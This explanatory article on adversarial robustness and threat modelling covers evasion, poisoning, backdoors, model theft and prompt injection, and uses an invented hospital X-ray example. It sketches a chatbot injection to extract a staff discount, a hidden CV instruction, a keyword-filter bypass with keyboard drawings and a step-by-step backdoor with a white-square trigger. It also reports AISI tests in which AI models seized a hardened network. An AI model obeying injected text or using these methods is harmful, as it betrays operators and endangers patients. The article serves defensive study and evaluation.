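# Robustness of AI systems against attack: threat models in healthcare, transport, finance, insurance and social security

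## What robustness, resilience and attack mean for an AI system

The robustness of an AI system against attack is how well it keeps doing its job while somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. The field that studies this is called adversarial machine learning. Much of its early work concerned spam filters and other security software. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Hospitals, carmakers, banks, insurers and benefit agencies now use AI systems to sort, score and advise, and in each sector different people have different reasons to want a wrong answer.

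### How a model is built, and where an outsider can reach it

Most such systems contain a machine-learning model, whose rules nobody writes by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect many emails, each labelled junk or legitimate. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers test the finished model on emails they kept out of the training. After they deploy it, the model labels each new email that arrives, often with no person watching.

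*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical account of robustness in machine learning, points out that a model's test score estimates its future error only if future data resemble the data already collected. Bad weather and new cameras can break that assumption, and an attacker breaks it deliberately.

Outsiders can get at a model at several points along this route. They can slip material into the training data, which for large models includes text and images from the open internet. Many organisations start from a model trained by another company and rely on third-party code, and outsiders can tamper with either. Once the model is running, they can shape its inputs, as spammers do, and collect its outputs to learn from them. Developers also connect language models (systems that read and write text, such as chatbots) to company documents, web browsers or a computer's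 command line. An outsider who can write something into one of those sources can influence the model without logging in to it.

### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out standard names for these interferences in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2. Their taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. It leaves out ordinary computer break-ins, which older cybersecurity taxonomies cover, and unintentional failures.

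The taxonomy's main division is between predictive and generative AI. A predictive system assigns a label or a number, as a spam filter does. A generative system produces new text, images or other content. The class depends more on how a system is used than on how it was built, so a language model that judges whether a product review is favourable counts as predictive. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals for attacks on predictive systems: to stop other people from using the system (a breach of availability), to make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (a breach of integrity), and to extract information that should stay hidden (a breach of privacy). For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker gets round the developer's restrictions to use the model for a forbidden purpose.

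An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. A spammer who respells a suspicious word to get past a filter is carrying out an evasion attack. The respelled message is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a model err. The alteration can also be a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition software miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else.

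How an attacker finds the right alteration depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings and can calculate which small change to the input raises the model's error most, make that change, and repeat the process while keeping the total alteration within a chosen limit. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the results on the real target, because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

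Real attackers may not need mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. The study covers only uncertain cases from one product, so it does not give a rate for attacks in general. But it shows that an evaluation limited to mathematically optimised attacks can miss methods that attackers use.

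Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data or components from which developers build the model. Suppose a spammer opens a few hundred mail accounts, sends advertisements to them and marks each one "not junk". If the provider trains the next version of its filter on those reports, the filter learns to let the advertisements through. Some poisoning reduces a model's overall performance, while some targets only a few inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the model so that it responds to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so the fault is hard to find by ordinary testing. The attacker usually needs to influence both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later inputs, to use it.

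Attackers can also steal training data or the model itself. Stealing data means recovering information about the examples a model was trained on. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether particular data was in the training set, for instance by using a photo app's responses to tell whether it was trained on a certain person's holiday pictures. Stronger attacks reconstruct the training examples themselves. Model extraction means learning a model's parameters or design, or enough about its behaviour to imitate it. A rival might send a paid translation service a great many sentences and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues put both kinds of theft under "privacy", although traditional cybersecurity would use the term "confidentiality".

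Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. These models receive their operator's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel, so an outsider can place instructions in text or images that the model reads and make it act against its intended use. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and give out a staff discount. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in a document or web page. For example, a job applicant uses white text to hide an instruction in a CV, so that the recruiter's AI assistant ranks this candidate first. Checking who may use the system does not help much against indirect injection, because the recruiter is a legitimate user who never sees the hidden instruction.

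Some attacks fit more than one category. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the user draws the word with keyboard characters. They list this under evasion, but it is equally a direct attack through the prompt. The choice of label makes no practical difference as long as someone has considered this route of attack.

### Natural robustness, adversarial robustness and resilience

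Many AI failures are not caused by an attacker. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, describes an image model that learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow, a shortcut that fails on pictures unlike those in its training data. Natural robustness is how well a system keeps its required behaviour under unintended noise, faults and changes in conditions. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and drift over time among such conditions. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps its required behaviour when someone deliberately tries to disturb it. It is assessed within a stated threat model, which defines which attackers are considered and what they can do.

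A model can be robust to natural disturbances but not to adversarial ones. In *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) note that natural disturbances are more likely in the real world, whereas adversarial ones are non-random and designed to maximise the model's error. An attacker searches for the model's weakest point, which random noise would seldom hit. A spam filter that handles a thousand accidental typing errors may therefore still fail on one misspelling that a spammer has found by trial and error.

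Some behaviour is hard to classify as either an attack or ordinary change. For example, website owners who fill their pages with popular search terms are adapting to a ranking system without breaking into it. Freiesleben and Grote treat such gaming as a separate kind of problem, in which a model's own predictions change how people behave. Under the definition above, it is adversarial if the owners intend to cause a wrong result and ordinary change if they are only responding to incentives, but it is seldom possible to tell which from the data.

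Resilience is broader than robustness. It is the ability to withstand an attack, limit its damage, keep working at a safe level and recover. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines several NIST definitions into a similar one, which includes preparation, continued operation "even if in a degraded or debilitated state", and full recovery within a time that suits the system's purpose. In the spam filter example, robustness concerns whether the crafted message gets past the filter. Resilience also covers whether the provider then notices, withdraws the message from inboxes, falls back on a cruder list of blocked senders and repairs the filter by the next morning. A service can therefore be resilient even when its model is fragile, or have a fairly robust model but no plan for when it fails.

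Authors do not distinguish robustness from resilience consistently. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) presents the two as distinct, but its example of robustness, a navigation app that adapts its routes to accidents and roadworks, is one that many readers would call resilience.

### The several meanings of "robust"

*Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) traces the idea of model robustness to the statistician George Box, who in 1979 called a procedure robust if its answers were "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Tocchetti and colleagues quote an older machine-learning definition, in which robustness is the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters. Neither definition involves an attacker. The machine-learning definition concerns errors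 inside the model, while most current work concerns changes to its inputs.

Standards bodies define robustness more broadly. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), a widely accepted definition comes from a 2021 draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 22989: the degree to which an AI system can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No system meets this definition if it is read literally. A camera-based system, for example, cannot maintain its performance when its lens is covered.

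NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary guide to managing AI risks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances" and gives "generalizability" as another name for it. The chapter places robustness under the heading "Valid and Reliable" and lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as common security concerns under "Secure and Resilient". The EU AI Act also names robustness and cybersecurity separately. Yet Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST two years later, use "robustness" for the ability to withstand those attacks. A supplier who reports that a product is robust in NIST's sense could therefore mean that it generalises well to new conditions or that it resists attackers. The wording may change, because the parent document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), is under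 revision. The White House has ordered deletions concerning misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not by themselves alter these definitions.

Research communities differ even more in what they mean by robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, found that in computer vision alone, researchers have used the word to mean accuracy on unseen test images, performance in new domains, tolerance of corrupted images and resistance to attack. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) concludes that the communities' understandings "overlap only a little".

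One might infer that the word is an umbrella over unrelated things and that people should drop it. Freiesleben and Grote consider that view and reject it, because they think the different uses share a structure with four parts. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable. There is a modifier, the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target one will accept. In their notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

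d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain D.

Here d measures how far the target has moved, "do(M = m)" means that someone actually sets the modifier to the value m, and α is the tolerance. For a spam filter, T could be the share of junk mail it catches, M the wording of the messages, D the rewordings a spammer could plausibly make, and α two percentage points. When there is an attacker, the most important words are "for every m", because a single rewording in D that moves T by more than α refutes the statement.

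The scheme is general enough to fit almost any use of the word "robustness", and its users have to choose the four parts themselves. It is useful because it helps them see what is missing from a bare claim that a system is robust. Tamponi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking two simpler questions, robustness of what and robustness to what. They conclude that a system may be robust in one context and not in another.

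### The robustness claim

The statement "this system is robust" has no definite meaning until one adds against whom, doing what, and by what criterion. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a robustness claim as an assertion that a named system, or a named part of one, keeps stated behaviour under stated conditions, judged by a stated criterion. In their example, which involves no attacker, an image classifier must keep a specified minimum accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated severity to the pictures.

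A claim about a spam filter's robustness to attack might be that the version now running at a certain mail provider will still stop at least 95 percent of the fraudulent messages it stops today, even if the sender can reword them and send up to 1,000 trial messages to their own account. The claim assumes that the sender cannot inspect the model. A test could show this claim to be false. It does not cover a sender who has obtained a copy of the model, or one who poisons the next version's training data through the "not junk" button. More generally, Owotogbe and colleagues write that evidence gathered under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

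They wrote the definition as groundwork for auditors, and 128 practitioners then rated the audit requirements based on it. About 81 percent of the ratings were favourable, but these are opinions, and the researchers have not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. They also warn that a sound claim can mislead in two ways. A claim about a model may not hold for the whole system, because failures can arise from how the model interacts with the data feeds and software around it. A claim can also go out of date if the developer updates the model or the incoming data changes after the tests.

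## How a threat model is built and what makes it effective

A threat model describes the attackers that the people responsible for a system have considered, including each attacker's goals, knowledge, access, abilities and budget. It also records what those people have left out. A robustness claim depends on the threat model because testers cannot decide which attacks to try without knowing what the attacker can do. Security engineers built threat models for ordinary software long before hospitals or banks used machine learning, and the procedure for an AI system is largely the same.

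In an invented example, a hospital takes several hundred chest X-rays a day, more than its radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) can read immediately. It has therefore bought a tool that sorts new images into an urgent and a routine group, and the radiologists read the urgent group first. They eventually read every image, so a mistake by the tool delays the radiologist's diagnosis but does not replace it. A delay of a few hours can still be dangerous for a patient with a collapsed lung.

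### Building the threat model step by step

The hospital's security team starts by drawing the system and the routes that data take through it. Images from the hospital's X-ray machines go into a digital archive, as do images that outside clinics send through a web portal. The tool fetches each new image from the archive, sorts it and passes the result to the software that displays the radiologists' queue. The radiologists' reports go back into the archive. Every three months the supplier retrains the model on the archived images, using labels that a program extracts from the reports.

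The team marks every place on the drawing where data pass from people the hospital has little control over into a part of the system the hospital relies on. The portal is an obvious example. The retraining route is easier to overlook because it is unused on most days, but anyone who can change the archive can influence the next version of the model.

The team then lists what is worth protecting, chiefly that radiologists see urgent images promptly. The list also includes patients' privacy, a working queue, and the accuracy of the archive, which doctors consult during treatment. An attacker can damage several of these without attacking the model itself.

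The next step is to identify the attackers and their motives. A clinic might want its own patients read sooner. An employee with a grudge might want to harm the hospital or discredit the tool, and a criminal gang might want a ransom. An attacker's motive determines which errors are useful. The clinic gains if the tool marks a routine image as urgent, but loses if it marks an urgent image as routine. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an attack targeted if it succeeds only by producing one specific error, and untargeted if any error will do.

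The team writes down what each attacker knows, what they can reach and change, and how much time and money they can spend. The clinic does not know how the model works. It never sees the tool's output, but it can guess whether the tool marked an image as urgent from how soon the report comes back. It has perhaps twenty suitable patients a month to experiment with.

A threat model should carefully specify how far an attacker can alter the input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom. At the first and strictest, the attacker is given an input and may make only changes that a person cannot detect. At the second, they may make any change that preserves the content. At the third, they may invent an input, provided it looks genuine. At the fourth, they may submit anything that carries a required content, such as the advertisement in a spam message. At the fifth, they may submit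 any input at all. The clinic belongs at the second level. A radiologist will eventually read the image, so it must still be a usable X-ray of the right patient, but nobody will object if it is brighter than usual or has a wider margin.

The team can now write out attack paths, which are the steps each attacker would take to reach their goal. The clinic alters an image on its own computer, sends it through the portal, notes how quickly the report returns, and adjusts the next image. The employee logs in to the archive, changes stored images and labels, and waits for the supplier to retrain the model. The gang's path involves no machine learning. They steal a clinic's password, find a way from the portal into the hospital's network, and encrypt the archive.

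The team then ranks the threats by risk. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a combination of how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the organisation and the use. The hospital might rank the gang's attack highest, since ransom attacks are common and would stop the queue. The clinic's attack is plausible but does limited harm, because each falsely urgent image delays the others by a few minutes. The employee's attack is unlikely but could kill someone. The team has no reliable frequencies for any of these attacks, so a rough ranking is better than a calculated score, which would look more precise than it is. The car industry has a formal method for ranking threats.

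Finally, the team records what it has excluded and why. It leaves out anyone who can tamper with the X-ray machines, because that person could hurt patients more directly. It leaves out theft of the model, because the supplier would bear the loss. It also assumes that only employees can alter the archive, because an outsider would need a skilled team and several weeks to break in that far. The reasons are as important as the exclusions, because a later reader can check whether they still hold.

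### What STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS contribute

A team that relies on its own imagination will miss attacks. One widely used aid is STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, and the team considers all six for each part of its system diagram.

| STRIDE heading | An example from the X-ray system |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A stranger sends images with a clinic's stolen password |
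| Tampering | An employee changes images or labels in the archive |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | The archive keeps no log, so nobody can show who changed an image |
| Information disclosure | An outsider obtains patients' images |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the portal until the queue stops |
| Elevation of privilege | A clinic's account turns out to allow changes to the archive |

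STRIDE suits the portal and the archive better than the model. A clinic that attacks the model by brightening its own X-ray has logged in properly and sent an image it is entitled to send. The team could classify this as tampering, but they probably would not have thought of the attack from that category alone.

ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, is more useful here. The US non-profit MITRE maintains it and arranges the techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, from gathering information about the target to causing the final damage. It also contains case studies of real incidents and of exercises by researchers. A team that works through the catalogue will come across evasion and poisoning and can check both against its drawing. But a listing does not show how often attackers use a technique, and new techniques are missing until somebody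 reports them. STRIDE's headings are very general, so they can still prompt a team to think of an attack that nobody has catalogued.

### One model under two threat models

Suppose the supplier claims that the version of the tool now running is robust in this sense: of the images it sorts correctly when they are unaltered, an attacker can move at most 2 percent into the wrong group. The claim is incomplete until the hospital specifies the attacker.

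| | Outside clinic | Employee with access to the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get routine images into the urgent group | Get urgent images into the routine group |
| Knowledge | Guesses from how quickly reports return | Knows when the supplier retrains the model, and on which data |
| Access | Can submit images through the portal | Can change stored images and labels, and new images before the tool reads them |
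| Budget | 20 trial images | Several weeks of unsupervised access |

The security team tests the claim by acting as the clinic would. It submits 20 trial images with different crops, brightness levels and added noise to see which alteration seems to work best, then applies that alteration to 500 new routine images. Six of them (1.2 percent) move into the urgent group, so the claim holds.

Now suppose the employee had planted a backdoor before the last retraining. They copied 300 archived images of collapsed lungs, added a small white square to one corner of each copy, and changed the labels from urgent to routine. Only the square distinguished these copies from other images of collapsed lungs, so the model could match the new labels only by treating the square as a sign of a routine case. The supplier's usual tests did not reveal the backdoor because none of the test images had a square.

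The team tests the claim against the employee by adding the square to 500 urgent images. The tool puts 480 of them, or 96 percent, into the routine group, so the claim fails.

The numbers are invented. Both tests use the same model with the same parameters, but the attackers differ in what they know and what they could alter beforehand. The clinic could draw the same square on its own images, but it doesn't know that the square affects the result, and drawing it would only push the clinic's patients back. Making the model less sensitive to brightness or noise would not stop the employee. To do that, the hospital would have to control who can alter the archive, which is a safeguard outside the model.

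### Whether the claim can fail, and whether it covers the whole system

A threat model is of little use if no test could contradict the claims based on it. If the hospital had written only that its tool withstands "sophisticated attackers", it could have explained away any failure by saying the attacker was more sophisticated than it meant. Gilmer and colleagues add that the attacker must be neither helpless nor all-powerful, because there is nothing to find out if some practical attack or defence always succeeds.

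Gilmer and colleagues also suggest a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will misread a genuine input. If the X-ray tool wrongly marks 5 percent of routine images as urgent, a clinic that sends 20 ordinary images can expect one to jump the queue. The supplier's claim does not cover this, because it counts only images that the tool sorts correctly to begin with. A defence that made the tool more reliable on altered images but raised its error rate on unaltered ones to 8 percent would help this attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found that many published defences raised the error rate on unaltered inputs.

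Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument in a separate note within it. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. An error that occurs once in a million random images is harmless if nobody can find it, but serious if an attacker can find it with a short calculation. Both points seem right for the X-ray tool. The frequency of errors matters to a clinic with 20 patients, while an attacker with a copy of the model needs errors that are easy to find.

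Much of the research has assumed an attacker at the strictest of the five levels, who starts from a random input and may alter it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to follow that rule and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers do not mind visible changes.

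A defence against slight changes to an image may offer little protection against other kinds of change. To show this, Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. Other researchers had tried and failed to break it by changing the brightness of any pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, as much as they liked, and left the digit readable. The defence failed on every image. Even drawing a line at random across the picture worked well, and half the time it produced an error within six attempts. These are small pictures of digits, so the result does not show how an X-ray model would behave.

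*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a similar point about photographs. Image classifiers fail on calculated pixel changes, but also on pictures that are merely shifted or rotated, and on pictures chosen because they looked likely to be misclassified. The paper therefore proposes a contest in which the attacker may submit any picture that unambiguously shows either a bird or a bicycle.

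An attacker may also find it easier to avoid the model. Researchers often justify work on slight changes to inputs with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to deceive a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and that it remains unclear how the usual research threat model applies to systems in use. A threat model for the X-ray tool that covered altered images but not the archive would also miss a route that may be easier for an attacker.

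### What real attackers do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that involved gradients (the calculations that guide a white-box attacker's changes to an input) or adversarial examples.

This group also did the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues report. Most of the pages the detector was uncertain about were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, attackers had used tricks that have been known for decades.

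Another of their case studies concerns Facebook's spam detection. The system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many trial messages. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. A spammer cannot easily infer the model's output, because the result depends on several layers and does not appear immediately. Testing the final model alone would show little about whether spam gets through.

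Research papers on adversarial machine learning seldom estimate the attacker's expenses or working time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on adversarial machine learning, of which 78 considered only deep learning. Just three of the 88 gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted the attacker's own working time. Most measured the attacker's effort by the number of queries sent to the model.

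A 2021 phishing contest shows why the number of queries alone is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Entrants had to get past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The contest did not require teams to submit as soon as they finished, but if they did, the winners saved queries by taking more time.

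Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model should describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and strategy with respect to the whole system, as well as the human effort an attack requires. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

Their evidence is limited because an attacker who slips past a detector has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn how it happened. An absence of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that there were none. The group's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". More recent papers have not added much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers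 using gradients, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. It adds the practical reason that outsiders cannot normally send trial queries to such software or see its parameters.

A test that uses gradients may be informative even if attackers never compute them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies a gradient attack to a working malware detector and considers the objection that real attackers wouldn't use gradients. It assumes that they would follow much the same procedure, but would pick changes at random and keep whichever worked best. A gradient attack would then be a quick substitute for repeated guessing. This is plausible for an attacker who can make thousands of guesses, but much less so for a clinic with 20 patients a month, which has few chances to guess.

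### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

An older tradition in security assumes that the attacker knows how the system is designed. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained its design, so that only the key had to stay secret. Designs leak through defectors, captured equipment or careful study, and replacing them is slow and expensive. A threat model that assumes the attacker doesn't know the design can become wrong as soon as the design leaks.

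The history of defences against adversarial examples strongly supports this tradition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some of them made the gradient calculation fail without removing the errors it would have found. Once the researchers knew how each defence worked, they adapted their attacks and circumvented seven of the nine. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

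Gilmer and colleagues explain that it matters greatly whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers had to choose a method before the defender built the model, the defender could collect examples of that method and train the model to resist them. In practice the defender usually has to commit first, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can design the attack around it.

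Kerckhoffs's rule does not transfer perfectly to machine learning. It assumes that the enemy lacks the cipher's key, which users can change quickly, but a trained model has no such key. The white-box attacker in the research literature knows every parameter, and so knows more than the enemy Kerckhoffs had in mind. Requiring every system to withstand such an attacker with unlimited time would be excessive.

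The hospital can reconcile the two positions by using them for different decisions. It should decide which threats deserve attention by considering what clinics, employees and gangs actually do and the resources they need to do it. When it tests a particular defence, it should tell the testers exactly how the defence is built, because otherwise it learns only that they failed to guess the design. Secrecy would be an especially poor protection for this tool because the supplier sells the same one to many hospitals, and an attacker needs only one copy.

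### Why a threat model ages

A threat model describes the attackers and the system at the time it was written. A hospital may later open its portal to more clinics, or a supplier may retrain the AI model. Attackers also acquire better tools, and researchers have measured how quickly this is happening for attacks on computer networks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

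In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether this was the start of a faster one. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks almost three times as long in a year. Doubling every 4.7 months makes them almost six times as long, which is a large change for an organisation that reviews its threat model annually.

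These figures are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. The newest models completed nearly all six, so the set can no longer measure those models well. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task to keep results comparable, so the figures understate what the models can do.

In December 2026 AISI reported a more demanding test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), using a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's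 hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run.

The models received only an objective, which suggests that a person without much hacking skill could use them for this part of an attack, though AISI did not measure this directly. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network, unlike that of a well-run organisation, had no security staff watching it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

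A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI therefore tested an attacker who was already partly inside the network, rather than the outside attacker it had assumed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test the two starting positions separately.

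The safeguards on OpenAI's public models are a barrier for now but may not be for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. On AISI's cyber tests, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models comparable in ability to the Astra models may appear in 2027.

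These tests matter for the X-ray tool, even though none involved deceiving an image model, because they bear on one of the hospital's exclusions. The security team had assumed that only employees could alter the archive, because breaking in from outside would take skilled attackers several weeks. If an outsider can do it in a day or two with a rented or downloaded model, someone who isn't an employee could plant the white squares, and staff vetting would not stop them. The team would then have to rank this attack higher, even though the tool itself has not changed.

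The NCSC has urged organisations to review risk assessments made in 2025 or earlier, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. The hospital could sensibly review its threat model at each quarterly retraining, and whenever it connects a new source of images or learns of an attack on a similar tool. Reviewers can start with the list of exclusions and check whether the reason given for each is still true.

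## How robustness is measured against a stated threat model

In the invented X-ray example, the hospital's security team altered 500 routine images as an outside clinic might, and six of them moved into the urgent group. That result depends on which alterations the team tried. Researchers usually aim for a stricter measure, the error rate when the attacker finds the most damaging alteration the threat model allows for each input.

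### Robust risk and the allowed set

Researchers call this measure robust risk. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines it for changes of limited size. For any kind of change, the definition becomes:

R(f) = E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over every x′ in S(x).

Here x is an input, such as an X-ray, and y is the correct answer. The model is f, and f(x′) is its answer to x′, an altered version of x. The loss L measures how bad that answer is when the correct one is y. In the simplest case, L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The allowed set S(x) contains x itself and every altered version of x that the threat model lets the attacker produce. The attacker picks the x′ in this set with the largest loss, and E averages that loss over inputs as they normally arrive.

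Suppose the X-ray tool misreads 5 of 100 unaltered images. An attacker could make it misread 19 of the other 95 by making an allowed alteration to each. The robust risk is 24 percent, and the robust accuracy, the share of images the tool reads correctly under every allowed alteration, is 76 percent. A tester who counts only the images the tool first read correctly would report an attack success rate of 19 out of 95, or 20 percent. The 24 and 20 percent figures describe the same tool, so a reader needs to know which images the tester counted.

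The set S(x) represents the threat model mathematically. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) says such a set "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". For the clinic, S(x) contains versions of an image that are cropped, brightened or given wider margins. If the portal trimmed every margin to a standard width, some of these versions would no longer be in S(x), and the robust risk would fall or stay the same without any change to the model.

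L can represent the attacker's goal, which for the clinic would mean counting only routine images that the tool marks as urgent. The attacker's knowledge and budget do not appear in the formula. The maximum assumes that the attacker always finds the worst alteration, and a clinic with 20 trial images would usually do less well. But E averages over ordinary inputs, so a clinic that can choose which patients' images to alter might do better than the average. The formula also covers only a finished model, so it does not measure how much damage an employee could do by poisoning the next version.

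### Limits on the size of a change

S(x) is usually the set of every x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The vertical bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and epsilon (ε) is the largest size allowed. Image researchers generally scale each colour value to lie between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.

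Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. Each picture has only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, which an attacker could reach by changing every value by about 2.3 steps or a single value by half its range.

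Zhao defends such limits because they make the attacker's power explicit and let others reproduce a test, but he adds that they do not fully capture what looks similar to a person. Moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can change most of its values by far more than 8 steps, although hardly anyone would notice. The limit therefore excludes shifts, rotations and crops. It suits loan applications even less, because an applicant may be able to change one entry easily and another not at all.

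Whether a model looks robust can also depend on the choice of norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 defended models on 1,000 pictures for each norm. One CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes gave correct answers for 66.5 percent of pictures under attack at the customary ℓ∞ limit and 64.2 percent at the ℓ2 limit. At an ℓ1 limit of 12, enough to turn twelve colour values from fully dark to fully bright, it gave correct answers for only 9.1 percent.

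The choice of ε also affects how models rank, because one model may do better against small changes and another against larger ones. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. They recommend reporting a curve of robust accuracy over a range of ε values. A hospital could then use the part of the curve that matches its own threat model.

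### What an attack test can show

An attack test searches S(x) for an input that the model gets wrong. It is impossible to try every input in S(x). Even if the attacker can change each value in a CIFAR-10 image only in whole steps, up to 8 in either direction, the number of possible altered images has about 3,780 digits.

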